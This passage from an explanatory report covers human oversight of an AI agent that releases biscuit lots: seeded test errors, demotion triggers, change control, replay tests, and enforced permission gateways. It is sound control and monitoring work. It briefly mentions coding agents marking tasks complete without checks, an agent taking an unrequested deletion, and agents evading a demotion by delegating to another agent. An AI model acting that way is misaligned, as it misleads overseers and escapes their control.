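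Seeding errors changes the technician's behaviour as well as measuring it. In the example, 600 audited lots would contain about 7 real errors, so adding 40 seeded ones raises the share of reviewed lots with an error from about 1% to 7%. Errors should be easier to notice when they are more common. In one experiment by Becker and colleagues, with 32 people, adding known targets with feedback raised detection of other targets from 68% to 76%. The measured catch rate therefore applies only while the plant keeps seeding errors.

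When participants searched for two kinds of target and the known targets were all of one kind, they became no better at finding the other kind. A plant that seeds only soft lots should not expect its technicians to notice more allergen errors. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* also found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan. For critical errors, a second reviewer may therefore be a better safeguard, with seeded checks used to measure how well the two reviewers perform together.

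The plant can also measure reviewers' effort directly. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI reviewer on financial summaries with one wrong figure and counted how many figures it looked up in the original accounts. The plant's software could similarly record whether the technician opened the metal-detector log before approving a lot.

### Preventing the release of a seeded error

A seeded error could cause real harm if the plant lost track of it. For example, if someone changed a real lot's label record as a test, a technician might approve milk biscuits in the wrong packs. The plant can prevent this by never attaching a seeded error to a lot that could leave the building. Its software should copy an old lot's record, alter the copy and give it a dummy lot number. The warehouse system must reject dummy numbers, so that nothing can ship even if the technician approves the altered record.

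A false record tests only how well technicians read records. The plant can test whether they notice soft biscuits by putting a marked tray of stale ones among the laboratory samples, which never go back to the production line. Someone should count the trays in and out each shift.

The software should reveal the test as soon as the technician answers, before anyone stops a line or traces a nonexistent lot. Technicians should know that the plant seeds errors but not when, and they should treat every error as real unless the software identifies it as a test. The plant must also keep seeded errors out of the agent's error profile and any examples used to improve the agent.

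### Loss of monitoring as a trigger

If audits stop or technicians miss most of the seeded errors, the plant no longer knows whether the agent is inside its promotion band. The plant should therefore extend HAIF's rule about checking capacity into another demotion trigger, which applies when the monitoring itself fails. It could use these conditions:

- Technicians complete less than 80% of the planned audits in a week.
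- They catch 5 or fewer of 10 seeded errors in three weeks.
- Laboratory results are more than five working days late.
- The data used to measure input drift are missing for a full day.

The limit for seeded errors allows for chance. A technician who normally catches 80% would catch 5 or fewer out of 10 about 3% of the time. If the catch rate fell to 40%, this would happen about 83% of the time.

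Demotion alone may not solve the problem, because *act after approval* requires more checking. A technician who is too busy to audit 10 lots a day properly will not manage 100, and may start approving them without looking. If the plant has staff to check only 40 lots a day, it should release 40 and hold the rest in the warehouse until more technicians are available.

Keeping back 60 lots a day soon fills a warehouse, so managers will want the audits to resume quickly. They may also be tempted to record audits that nobody carried out. Seeded checks help expose this, because the planted errors will go uncaught.

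## Equipment, recipe and model changes that invalidate past evaluation

Audits and control charts can reveal a problem only after the agent has made errors. But a plant that replaces an oven knows the date in advance, and it should reduce the agent's autonomy before the first lot comes out, because the agent's record predicts future errors only while the conditions that produced it stay the same. How well the record predicts errors on the new oven depends on how similar the two ovens are, which can't be determined from the record.

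### Valid and applicable evidence

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* separates two properties of evidence that people easily confuse. Evidence is valid if it is genuine and still in date. It is applicable if present conditions match the assumptions under which someone collected it. An item *e* may support a claim about the agent at time *t* only if

Valid(*e*, *t*) and Applicable(*e*, *X*ₜ)

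where *X*ₜ is the current state of the agent, the systems it depends on and its surroundings. The claims that survive this test then go through a written policy, which determines how much the agent may do, up to a ceiling that a person has set.

After an oven change, the plant's promotion record is still valid, because a technician did check 1,000 lots and find 24 errors. Nobody has to correct or delete anything, but the record no longer applies to soft and burnt biscuits. If the new oven breaks down and the plant puts the old one back, the record can apply again, provided that nothing else has changed.

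The paper tests the idea with software that controls a trading agent connected to a simulated broker. At first, the agent could place live orders of up to $10,000 on its own. The test then switched the market from a normal state to one in which nobody had evaluated the agent. The agent, its instructions and its credentials stayed the same. All the evidence was still valid, but it no longer applied, so the software stopped live trading and let the agent only propose orders of up to $1,000 for a practice account. When the market returned to normal, the agent regained its earlier authority. Replacing the agent's model also reduced its authority, but changing a dashboard's theme did not.

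These tests show only that the software follows its rules. The market's state was a setting in the test, and someone had declared beforehand which evidence depended on it. According to the paper, the software does not discover dependencies that nobody has listed. If nobody at the biscuit plant realised that the agent's record depends on the brand of packing film, the software would ignore a change of film. The tests also did not measure whether reducing the agent's authority prevented losses.

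### Why drift detection is too slow

Suppose the plant replaces the ovens on both lines and leaves the agent at *act with sampled review*. The new ovens dry the surface of the biscuits faster than the middle, so the moisture readings look normal for lots that will turn soft. The agent now wrongly releases 4% of lots, up from 0.4%.

With 100 decisions a day and a 10% audit, the technician checks 10 lots a day and finds an average of 0.4 errors. The technician therefore finds the first error after about 250 decisions, or two and a half days, and by then about ten bad lots have gone out.

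A single audited error is weak evidence of a change, because the old error rate would also produce one every 25 working days. The CUSUM chart with a limit of 3 raises an alarm after three or four errors close together. This takes about nine working days on average, during which the agent releases about 36 bad lots. With the lower limit, two errors within about 135 audited decisions raise an alarm, but this still takes about five days, during which the agent releases about 20 bad lots.

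An input-drift measure might react sooner, but it would only tell the plant about ovens that its own engineers had installed.

### The change notice as a trigger

The plant can avoid this delay by using the change notice to trigger the drop in the agent's level. A change notice is the form an engineer fills in before altering equipment, a recipe or software. It should name the first lot affected and the entries in the promotion scope that will no longer be true, so that the agent's level for the affected lots drops before the plant makes them.

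Software can apply this rule lot by lot. Each lot's record already contains the recipe, and the plant can add the oven's ID number, the sensors' serial numbers and the agent's version. The warehouse system compares these details with the promotion scope and sends any lot that doesn't match to the technician for approval. If the plant replaces only one oven, the agent keeps its autonomy level on the other line.

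Anything missing from the scope should count as outside it. The trading software, for example, allowed an order for a listed share but refused one for options, which were outside the agent's scope, and one for a new type of derivative that nobody had listed.

Sometimes the new ovens will be harmless, and the plant will have done about 90 extra checks a day without preventing any errors. But it cannot know this beforehand, and it needs the record from those checks to promote the agent again.

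### Change control for medicines, meat and car parts

Manufacturers faced this problem long before they used AI, and several industries have rules about how a change affects an earlier approval.

The rule closest to the plant's case is in section 10 of PIC/S's draft Annex 22. It puts the AI model, the system around it and the whole process it serves under change control, so the manufacturer must assess and document any change and decide whether to retest the model. This includes changes to physical objects that the model uses as input, such as a new kind of glass in the vials that a camera system inspects. The manufacturer must fully justify any decision not to retest.

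In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, consultant Sachin Bhandari describes what happened at a drug company without such a rule. The company used an AI tool to rate the risk of quality events. The tool was trained on data from a site that made sterile products, but the company also used it at a packaging site. There, it rated events low or medium when they lacked words from its training data, such as "sterile", though some should have been rated high. The quality team approved every rating because each looked plausible on its own. The pattern appeared only when somebody compared several months of ratings by site. The company now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a new site.

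This case also warns that demoting an agent may not be enough to catch its errors. At *act after approval*, the biscuit plant's technician would see lots from the new ovens one at a time, as the quality team saw the ratings, and could miss a pattern across them. The technician should therefore also compare the share of lots the agent holds from the new ovens with the share it held from the old ones, and break open biscuits instead of only reading records.

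The draft covers only models that stay fixed during use and always give the same output for the same input, and it says language models should not be used in critical applications. A medicines plant that followed it could not let an agent built on a language model release lots by itself, however good the agent's record was.

That exclusion may not remain in the final text. *European GMP Regulations* (Paris, 2026) reports that many respondents to the 2025 consultation opposed a ban on particular technologies and preferred rules based on the risk of each use. EMA, the EU's medicines agency, organised a workshop for 30 June and 1 July 2026 to gather expert evidence. On 4 November 2026, Pharmaceutical Online still described Annex 22 as a draft, after about 1,300 comments. According to Scilife, a software vendor, the agency aimed to give the European Commission a final text in the fourth quarter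 of 2026, but nobody had announced when it would take effect.

The federal rule 9 CFR 417.4 requires US meat and poultry plants to reassess their HACCP plans, which list food-safety hazards and the controls for each, at least once a year and whenever a change could affect the hazard analysis. Its examples include changes in raw materials or their source, product formulation, processing methods, production volume, personnel and packaging. If a reassessment after a change finds the plan still adequate, the plant must record why. The rule does not cover biscuits, but its list would suit a biscuit plant. Production volume and personnel are easy to forget, and both could affect an agent's track record. For instance, if the plant adds a night shift with new operators, the notes the agent reads may become shorter and less reliable.

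Car makers go further and make suppliers prove a changed process again. Under the Production Part Approval Process (PPAP), a supplier must notify the customer of changes such as new tooling, a different material or a move to another factory, and usually needs a new approval before shipping parts. To get it, the supplier does a trial run on the production equipment, normally of at least 300 consecutive parts. If the supplier checked all 300 and found no defects, the 95% upper bound on the defect rate would be about 1%. The supplier must also notify the customer when tooling has stood unused for a year. The biscuit plant could adopt this rule for seasonal products, because by the time a Christmas recipe returns after eleven months, the flour and perhaps the staff have changed.

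### What each change leaves of the record

A change rarely affects every type of error. New ovens can make biscuits soft or burnt, but they don't affect how well the agent compares labels with recipes. So the plant can keep part of the record if it knows what each type of error depends on.

| Change | What survives of the record | Level for the affected lots |
|---|---|---|
| Like-for-like part, such as an identical conveyor belt | All of it | Unchanged, with extra audits for a day |
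| New oven | Results on labels and metal-detector logs, but not on soft or burnt biscuits | *Act after approval* |
| Reformulation | Results on metal-detector logs, since both the label and the texture may change | *Act after approval*, or *advise* if the recipe contains a new allergen |
| New flour supplier, same specification | Most of it, if deliveries stay within the range already on record | Unchanged, with twice as many audits for two weeks |
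| Sensor recalibration | All of it if the sensor was within tolerance; otherwise nothing that relied on the sensor since its last good check | Unchanged if it was within tolerance, otherwise *act after approval* |
| New model | The saved lots and their correct answers, but not the agent's error rates | *Advise* until the model passes a replay test, then *act after approval* |
| New prompt or tool | The saved lots and their correct answers | *Act after approval*, with a replay test before the plant considers promotion |

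Sensor recalibration is easy to get wrong because it looks like a pure improvement. Suppose the moisture sensor read slightly too damp during the promotion period, and an engineer adjusted the agent's instructions to compensate. If a technician later corrects the sensor but nobody updates the instructions, the agent treats lots as drier than they are and starts to release damp ones.

The plant should also decide in advance what counts as a change. *Guidance for assessment and evaluation of changes to drug delivery systems*, written for makers of devices such as injectors, includes changes to work instructions, storage, transport, labelling and the source of materials, as well as new components and software. A plant that counts only changes to machinery would miss most of these.

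"Like for like" also needs a definition. A replacement belt with the same part number probably qualifies. A moisture sensor of the same model may not, because its readings can differ from the old sensor's by enough to change a decision from hold to release. The plant can run both sensors side by side on 30 lots before deciding whether the new one qualifies.

### Counting old decisions at a reduced weight

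Between keeping the old record and discarding it, the plant can count each old decision as a fraction of a new one. Statisticians call a Bayesian version of this method a power prior, because the weight enters the calculation as an exponent. With a weight of one tenth, the earlier formula for 1,000 clean decisions, (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰, becomes (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰. When there are no errors, the 95% upper bound is

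1 − 0.05^(1 / (*w* × *n*ₒₗ𝒹 + *n*ₙₑw))

where *w* is the weight and the two counts are the old and new decisions. For the plant's 1,000 old decisions without a critical error, this gives:

| Weight | Old decisions count as | Bound before any new decisions | New clean decisions needed to reach 0.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.3% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 500 | 0.6% | 500 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 3% | 900 |
| 0 | 0 | none | 1,000 |

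A weight of one tenth raises the bound on critical errors from 0.3% to about 3%. It saves only one day of full review out of ten, so it is hardly worth debating. A weight of one half saves five days, but it requires a strong assumption about how similar the ovens are.

Old evidence can also hide a problem. Suppose the agent makes 3 minor false releases in its first 100 decisions on the new ovens, after 4 in 1,000 on the old ones. If the old decisions count at full weight, the combined rate is 7 in 1,100, or 0.64%, which is inside the promotion band. If they count at one tenth, it is 3.4 in 200, or 1.7%. The new decisions alone give 3%. If the old rate of 0.4% still held, the chance of 3 or more errors in 100 decisions would be only about 0.8%. When old and new results disagree this much, the plant should set the weight of the old decisions to zero. It should also calculate demotion triggers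 from new decisions alone, and use old ones only to shorten the wait for a promotion.

The weight cannot be calculated from the old record, so somebody has to choose it. An engineer who knows both ovens can judge how similar they are, and a quality manager can judge the consequences if the engineer is wrong. The production manager benefits from the labour saving, so should not decide alone. As with the limits of the promotion band, whoever chooses the weight should fix it before seeing any results from the new ovens. By the logic of the draft Annex 22, a weight of one half means skipping half of the retest, so it needs a written justification.

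If the plant has changed ovens before, it can compare the agent's error rates before and after each change to decide how much weight past results deserve. Even two or three earlier changes are better evidence than an opinion, though the sample is small. Without such data, I would give no weight to past results that the change plausibly affects, such as moisture checks after an oven change, and full weight to those it plainly doesn't, such as label checks. A single intermediate weight for the whole record is harder to defend because it would count the moisture results too much and the label results too little.

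People who agree about the evidence may still disagree about the level of autonomy it supports. In one trading test in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, two policies started from the same facts after the same change. The cautious policy ended live trading and limited orders to $1,000, while the other kept live trading with a limit of $5,000. The plant therefore has to write down how much risk it accepts after a change as well as how it weighs the evidence.

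### Replaying old lots on a new model

The plant can evaluate a change to the agent faster than a change to the process. If it replaces the agent's model but leaves the ovens and recipes alone, the old lots are still typical of the work. The plant can give the new model the saved records of all 1,000 lots and compare its answers with what the technician found. This replay test might take an hour, whereas building a new live record takes ten working days.

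After a reformulation, the same test would be almost useless. Suppose biscuits made to the old recipe stay crisp at up to 3% moisture, but those made to the new one only at up to 2.5%. The agent should release a lot at 2.8% under the old recipe but hold it under the new one. An unchanged agent would score as well as before on the old lots but wrongly release new lots between 2.5% and 3%. The plant has to build a new record from biscuits made to the new recipe, perhaps in trial lots before it starts selling them.

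A replay test should compare answers lot by lot as well as in total. JRC, the European Commission's research centre, discusses how to tell whether a modified AI model has become a different one. One of its approaches compares either what the two models can do or how they answer individual questions. Suppose the plant's old model made 24 errors on the 1,000 lots and the new one makes 20. The new model might have corrected 14 of the old errors, repeated 10 and made 10 new ones. If the two models were equally good, a split between corrected and new errors at least this uneven would still happen about 54% of the time. The technician learns more from reading the 10 new errors. If several are lots where the new model ignored a failed metal-detector test, the plant should reject the new model even though it made fewer errors overall.

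The saved lots contain very few critical defects, so the replay should include the altered records described earlier, which omit an allergen or show a failed detector test. One simple rule is that a model that misses any of these defects cannot move beyond *advise*.

Several things can make a replay test misleading:

- **Reused cases.** An engineer who keeps rewriting the prompt until the agent gets every saved lot right has fitted the prompt to those lots. The draft Annex 22 requires manufacturers to keep test data away from developers, and to record when and how often they use it. The plant could let its engineer see half of the lots and reserve the other half for the final test.
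- **Varying answers.** A language model may answer differently when it sees the same lot twice. The plant should run borderline lots several times and count the share of wrong answers.
- **Missing information.** The biscuit agent reads a fixed record, which the plant can save. If a new model would have asked the laboratory for a second moisture test, the saved record has no result to give it.

The last problem is much worse for agents that take many steps, because their early actions determine their later inputs. For these agents, the plant could run the new model alongside the old one on live work, without letting the new one act, and have the technician examine the lots on which they disagree. If they disagree on 3% of lots, the technician has only three a day to examine, but this check will miss lots on which both models are wrong.

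### Timing and record-keeping for replay tests

Coding agents are well suited to replay tests because a team can easily rerun software tests. *Soei*, the scheme that demotes a coding agent when repeated tests go badly after a model upgrade, also reports on 45 real coding-agent sessions from April to October 2026. In an estimated 23% of the episodes in which an agent edited code, nobody and nothing independently checked the code after the last edit. The estimate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 17% to 36%. Of 322 to-do items that agents marked complete after editing, 186 had no check between the edit and the claim.

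The plant can make the same mistake when it changes an agent. Suppose an engineer runs the replay test on Monday, then corrects one sentence of the prompt on Tuesday and puts the agent to work. The working version is then untested. The warehouse system can prevent this by storing a fingerprint of the tested version, a short code calculated from the prompt, the settings and the model's name. If the working agent's fingerprint differs, the promotion doesn't apply.

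Whether the plant can run a replay test also depends on what it saves. *Soei* describes a log designed to protect privacy, which contains a tamper-evident history of events but none of the content. The software can rebuild the same account of a project from this log every time, but nobody could use the log to give an old task to a new model, because it doesn't contain the task. For a replay test, the biscuit plant needs to save the full inputs for each lot, the technician's finding and the old model's answer.

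### Changes imposed by a supplier

The plant does not always choose when its agent changes. For example, OpenAI retired its GPT-5.5 model from some of its products in October 2026. Customers whose agents used GPT-5.5 through those products had to switch to another model, whether or not anyone had tested the replacement.

A model's retirement is a step change, and a published date gives the plant time to prepare. The plant can run the replay test on the likely successor while the old model is still available, then run both in parallel for a few weeks. If the successor isn't ready by the retirement date, the agent drops to *advise* when the plant switches models. The old model's saved answers become more valuable after that because nobody can generate them again.

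When choosing a supplier, the plant should ask for a fixed, named version, a minimum notice period and a promise to announce every change. Thirty days' notice gives the plant time for a replay test and about 20 working days, or 2,000 lots, of side-by-side running. A plant that buys "the latest version" accepts unannounced changes and has no fixed agent version to enter in its promotion scope.

### Undeclared changes

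A trigger based on change notices fails when nobody sends one. A supplier may update a model without telling the plant, or a mechanic may fit a different sensor to get the line running. The draft Annex 22 calls for effective measures to detect unauthorised changes to the model, and the plant needs similar measures for its equipment.

Comparing fingerprints is enough for the parts of the agent that the plant controls. The plant cannot fingerprint a model that runs on a supplier's computers, so it has to monitor the model's answers. Standard Intelligence, a vendor of compliance guidance, recommends sending the supplier's model a fixed set of inputs on a schedule and checking the answers for differences. It cautions that such sentinel tests miss subtle changes.

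A larger set of saved lots is more likely to reveal a silent update. If an update alters the agent's answer on 2% of lots, a random set of 50 has about a 64% chance of including at least one of them. Rerunning the same 50 lots the next day adds little. Borderline lots are a better choice than random ones because their answers are more likely to flip when a model changes slightly. Since a language model's answers may vary even without an update, the plant first has to run the set several times on an unchanged model to learn how many differences are normal.

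The plant can check for unreported equipment changes by comparing the parts mechanics take from the store with the change notices for the same week. A new sensor with no matching notice needs an explanation. Barcode labels on sensors and ovens also help, because the software can read the serial number instead of relying on someone to type it.

When the plant discovers an undeclared change, it should demote the agent for the affected lots and work out when the change happened. If nobody knows, it should assume the earliest possible date, which is just after the last check that would have revealed the change. The technician then examines lots made since that date that are still in the warehouse.

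Slow paperwork encourages undeclared changes. *Change Control for Computerised Systems* recommends a graduated procedure and describes a limit such as one year as unacceptable for an urgent software fix. The biscuit plant could let a mechanic change a part immediately and scan its barcode, with the full notice due the next working day. The scan alone would send the affected lots to a technician.

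### Small changes that add up

A plant can also leave its promotion scope through a series of changes that are each too small to trigger a demotion. Suppose an operator raises the oven temperature by 1°C each month to save time. Each step is well within ordinary variation, and each new setting is correctly described in its notice as almost the same as last month's. After eight months, the oven is 8°C hotter than it was during any of the decisions in the promotion record.

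The plant should therefore compare each change with the conditions when the agent was promoted, not the latest ones. It can record the range of temperatures, speeds and flour moisture that the 1,000 decisions covered. When any of these leaves its range, the agent drops to *act after approval* for the affected lots, even if the latest change was small.

Changes such as a new belt, a new label printer and a different cleaning product have no common scale, but the plant can reduce the weight of its record slightly after each one. If it keeps 95% of the weight each time, 1,000 decisions count as about 600 after ten changes and about 360 after twenty. The upper bound on critical errors rises from 0.3% to 0.5% and then to about 0.8%. The 95% is a guess, but it shows how quickly the record is losing value and gives the plant a reason to schedule new checks. A yearly reassessment, like the one the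 US requires for meat and poultry, can also reveal combinations of changes that nobody considered when approving each one separately.

Agents that learn while they work create the same problem in software. An agent might store a note after every correction and consult its notes when assessing the next lot. After a month it may behave quite differently, although its model and prompt are the same. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* gives the example of a trading agent that updates its own memory and learns a new way to place orders. Earlier test results remain valid for the old behaviour but don't apply to the new behaviour, even if it is an improvement. The draft Annex 22 avoids the problem by ruling out models that learn during critical use. The biscuit plant could instead collect the agent's new notes during the week, run the replay test with them on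 Friday and put them into use on Monday as a new version.

### Frequent changes and the cost of starting again

Factories change constantly, and a rule that resets the record each time may never let an agent keep its promotion. This is a serious practical objection. Suppose qualifying changes arrive at random, on average every *c* working days, and each leads to *d* days of full review, starting again if another change arrives in the meantime. The share of time the agent spends at *act with sampled review* is the chance that no change occurred in the last *d* days, which is

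*e*^(−*d* / *c*)

With ten days of review and a change every 60 days, the agent works at the highest level 85% of the time. The share falls to 61% with a change every 20 days and to 14% with one every five days. At that last rate, the plant might as well leave the agent at *act after approval*.

Narrower resets help, but they still leave a lot of review. Suppose the change every five days is always to the recipe of one of ten products, so each product changes only every 50 days. Each product accounts for just 10 lots a day, and the plant needs 299 clean lots to bring the bound on soft biscuits below 1%. That takes at least 30 working days, so each product spends at most about 55% of its time at the highest level. This is much better than 14%, but nearly half of the plant's output still needs full review.

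The plant can also make several changes on the same day, so that one period of review covers them all. If errors then rise, it will be harder to tell which change caused the rise. Grouping works best for changes that affect different types of error, such as a new label printer and a new oven, because the type of error that increases will usually show which change to investigate.

Some processes will still change too often for the agent to earn a promotion. A bakery that tries a new recipe every week never makes enough of the same biscuit to learn how often the agent is wrong about it. Its managers have no record that applies to next week's recipe, so the agent stays at *act after approval*, even if they feel that this punishes a good agent. At that level, it can still do the reading and prepare each decision, which may be most of the work.

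## How a demotion is carried out and autonomy regained

The biscuit plant has to demote its agent while production continues. Suppose that at 14:10 on a Tuesday, a technician confirms that the agent released one lot after a failed metal-detector test because it applied a retest note to the wrong line. Several other lots it released are waiting for a forklift, and a new lot is finished about every ten minutes. The plant must change the agent's permissions, stop the waiting lots from leaving, hand release decisions to people, recheck earlier lots and investigate the cause, roughly in that order.

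### Changing the permissions

The plant should enforce the lower autonomy level in the warehouse system. If it only adds a line to the agent's instructions, the agent could ignore or misread that line and still release lots.

*Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, from Amazon's cloud-computing business AWS, describes one way to enforce a demotion. A gateway between the agent and its tools checks every action against written policies. A demotion adds a policy that forbids certain actions, and one prohibition overrides any number of permissions. The gateway also stops listing the forbidden tools, so the agent is unlikely to try them. In an emergency, operators can add a single policy that denies everything, typically within seconds. AWS sells the components and reports no results, so its description is not evidence that the design works.

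Under AWS's delegation rule, an action that one agent passes to another gets the lowest autonomy level of any agent in the chain. Without such a rule, the demoted biscuit agent could ask a transport agent to ship a lot that the biscuit agent may no longer release.

AWS's software lowers the agent's autonomy level and also reinstalls the last version that passed its tests. Reinstalling helps if a new prompt caused the fault, but not if a change in the flour did. The plant should save a copy of the faulty version before the reinstall, because the investigators will need to rerun it. The technician can then confirm that the demotion worked by having the agent try to release a dummy lot.

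### How far and how widely to demote

Dropping the agent one level to *act after approval* is enough for the misapplied retest note, provided the technician reads the detector log before approving a release. The plant should drop the agent to *advise* if its account of the records is unreliable, for example if it reports a failed test as passed, because a technician who sees a release ready to approve may trust that account. The plant should also choose *advise* if the agent has taken an action nobody asked for, as in the PocketOS deletion, because the approval step may not cover its next mistake.

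A demotion can also narrow what a level covers. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* treats authority as a set of separate limits on actions, amounts, places and approvals, so an organisation can tighten one without changing the others. The biscuit plant could let the agent keep releasing plain biscuits but require approval for anything with an allergen.

How widely to demote depends on where the cause could operate:

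| What the plant knows | Where the agent loses autonomy |
|---|---|
| The agent misread a note | Every line and every site that uses the same model and instructions |
| Line 2 has a new oven | Line 2 only |
| The flour is damp | Products made with that flour |
| The supplier changed the model without notice | Every agent on that model, whatever its task, until it passes a replay test |
| Nothing yet | Every copy of the agent on this task, until the investigation rules some out |

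In *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale*, the agent drops a level of autonomy for a category of network incident if too many repairs in that category fail. If failures rise across all categories, the whole system can return to giving advice. The paper doesn't give the failure rates that trigger either response.

Demoting by error type is harder at the biscuit plant, because the agent makes one release decision for the whole lot. But if the agent has trouble only with soft biscuits, the plant can split the check, so that the technician confirms the moisture result and the agent continues to check labels and detector logs. If that takes the technician two minutes per lot instead of five for a full review, daily review time falls from 8.3 hours to 3.3.

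### Queued actions and authority versions

Lowering the agent's level doesn't stop actions it has already started. The agent may have released a lot at 14:05 and been demoted at 14:10, with no forklift due to move the lot until 14:30. If the driver's screen just shows "released", the lot will still leave at 14:30.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* numbers each version of an agent's authority. In its example, a trading agent gets approval for an order under version 41, and the order waits in a queue. New evidence then reduces the agent's trading limit, which raises the version number to 42. When the software is about to send the order, it compares the two numbers and refuses, because the approval belongs to version 41. The agent may submit the order again, but the order must pass every check under version 42.

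At the biscuit plant, each release would carry the version number, which the warehouse system would check against the current one when the lot reached the loading door. A lot without a valid decision must stay on hold. Otherwise, the demotion could also cancel the agent's earlier holds and let those lots leave.

The paper tested this on a simpler case. An order approved under version 1 arrived after the version had risen to 2, and the software refused it before it reached the simulated broker. When an unrelated change left the version number the same, the order went through. The test passed the old order straight to the software, so it did not show how the method works with a real queue.

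A single version number covers everything the agent may do. If the plant demotes the agent on line 2 only, the system will also refuse its waiting releases from line 1. The technician then has to make a few extra approvals, which the plant could avoid by giving each line its own version number. The number stays the same if a technician withdraws approval for a single lot, because the agent's general authority has not changed. The paper proposes a second version number for such cases, but its software does not include one.

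If the system compares the numbers only when the agent requests a release, every lot already in the queue can still leave after a demotion. A check just before the door opens stops nearly all of them, but a demotion could still arrive between the check and the opening. To prevent this, the system has to compare the numbers and change the lot's status in a single database step. A scanner that has lost its network connection should refuse all releases, since its stored number may be out of date.

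None of this can bring back lots that have already left the plant, so the plant needs its recall procedure for those. The version number also doesn't stop releases affected by a fault nobody has noticed. If the agent first misread a note on Friday, every release it made until Tuesday afternoon carried a current version number.

Stopping an agent halfway through a task can create new problems. The network agents in *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* save a device's settings before changing anything, so that the software can restore them. At the biscuit plant, the technician should look for lots that have shipping labels but no valid release, because a driver might load them by mistake.

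### The takeover as a hazard

The technician now has to review all 100 lots a day. At five minutes each, that takes

100 × 5 minutes = 500 minutes ≈ 8.3 hours

compared with 1.7 hours for a 20% sample. A demotion also tends to come when more lots than usual have something wrong with them. If one lot in ten needs another 20 minutes, the total rises to 11.7 hours.

A technician who has six hours a day to spare will clear 72 ordinary lots and leave 28. Unless the plant finds more technicians, it has to slow the lines or hold the excess lots. It may also have to return to the procedure it used before it had an agent, in which technicians decide from the original records.

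| Response | When it fits | Cost | New risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow the lines to 72 lots a day | The shortage will last for weeks | 28 lots of lost production a day | Biscuits may bake differently at the lower speed |
| Hold the other 28 lots | The shortage will last for days | Space for 150 lots fills in just over five days | Managers press the technician to hurry as space runs out |
| Return to the former procedure | The agent's summaries are unreliable | 13.3 hours of review a day, at eight minutes a lot | Staff have forgotten the procedure, or the forms are out of date |

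Holding lots is usually the best first response because the plant can start immediately and reverse it later. The former procedure makes the shortage worse, so the plant will probably need to combine it with one of the others.

The technician may also be out of practice. Bara warns that experienced staff catch AI errors well at first but get worse over months of reduced practice, without anyone noticing. He cites Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out in 1983 that the more reliable an automated system is, the less prepared its operators are to step in when it fails. Bara adds that checking AI output well takes the same skills as the work itself, so the people whose time the organisation wanted to save have to do the checking.

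Critical defects are rare at the biscuit plant. A technician who reviews every lot sees a critical defect about every three working days. With a 20% sample, the technician sees one about every 17 working days, or only seven or eight in six months.

Bara mentions Jocham and Sutherland's guide for software teams, which recommends "manual days" to preserve skills. One day a month, the plant's technicians could decide on every lot before they see the agent's answer. This would take about 6.7 hours more than the usual sample, but the technicians would practice taking over and produce 100 checked decisions. Since most days have no lot with a critical defect, the plant should add some altered records to the queue.

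### Choosing which earlier lots to recheck

The agent may have made the same mistake before, so the plant can search its records for released lots that had both a failed detector test and a retest note. Suppose the current version has made 2,000 decisions and the search finds 12 such lots. The technician can recheck them all in an hour. Rechecking a random sample of 100 lots would take more than eight hours, and the sample would miss all 12 about 54% of the time.

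When a control chart triggers the demotion, there may be no such feature to search for. The technician can start from the date when the CUSUM was last at zero and go back a few more days, because that date is only an estimate of when the change began.

If a fault affects every lot after it begins, the plant can find when it began much faster. Suppose a moisture sensor failed at some point in the last 1,000 lots and the laboratory has kept biscuits from each. The technician tests the middle lot and compares the result with the sensor's reading. If they agree, the fault began later, and if they disagree, it began in that lot or earlier. Each test halves the number of possible lots, so about ten tests are enough. This method doesn't work for errors that affect only 1.2% of lots, because finding one sound lot gives almost no evidence of when the problem began.

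The plant can also give the old records to a repaired version of the agent and recheck the lots that the original version marked "release" but the repaired version marks "hold". This will miss any lot that both versions get wrong.

The technician also has to check the day's own lots, and 300 rechecks would take 25 hours. The technician should start with possible critical errors in lots that are still in the warehouse, then move on to lots at the supermarkets' depots. For critical errors in lots already sold, the plant may need to start a recall before it has finished checking. The technician can leave soft biscuits that customers bought a month ago until later.

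### Switching rules in acceptance sampling

Buyers of manufactured goods have similar rules for deciding how closely to inspect a supplier. In acceptance sampling, an inspector checks a random sample from each lot and accepts or rejects the lot based on the number of defects. The US Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989), also known as MIL-STD-105E, provides for normal, tightened and reduced inspection. Tightened inspection has stricter acceptance criteria than normal inspection, and reduced inspection uses smaller samples.

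| Move | Condition |
|---|---|
| Normal to tightened | The inspector rejects 2 lots out of 5 or fewer in a row |
| Tightened to normal | The inspector accepts 5 lots in a row |
| Normal to reduced | The inspector accepts at least 10 lots in a row, their samples contain few enough defects, production is steady and reduced inspection is desirable |
| Reduced to normal | The inspector rejects 1 lot, a sample gives an unclear result, production becomes irregular or delayed, or other conditions justify the move |
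| Tightened to no acceptance | The number of rejected lots during tightened inspection reaches 5 |

Inspection starts at the normal level. If acceptance stops, it can resume only after corrective action, under tightened inspection. Lots that the supplier resubmits after a rejection don't count towards a switch between levels. SQC Online's *Switching Rules (MIL-STD-105E, Z1.4)* gives one chart for both MIL-STD-105E and its civilian counterpart, ANSI/ASQ Z1.4. SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)* shows similar rules in the international standard.

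At the biscuit plant, the agent corresponds to the supplier, a batch of its decisions to a lot, and *act with sampled review* to reduced inspection. A supplier loses reduced inspection when production becomes irregular, even if the inspector has accepted every lot. Likewise, a change notice can demote the agent before it makes an error, because neither demotion requires anyone to show that quality has fallen.

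Reduced inspection also has a rule for unclear results. If a sample has too many defects for clear acceptance but too few for rejection, the inspector accepts the lot but returns to normal inspection from the next one. Similarly, the plant can release a sound lot and still lower the agent's level because of how the agent reached its decision.

The standard applies its switching rules separately to each class of defect, as the plant does with its promotion bands. But the standard's sampling plans don't cover acceptable defect rates below 0.01%. The plant's tolerable rate for critical false releases is 0.0004%, so it cannot rely on these plans for its most dangerous errors.

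The arithmetic of the first rule shows how well it separates good suppliers from bad ones. If the inspector rejects each lot with probability *p*, the chance of at least two rejections in five lots is

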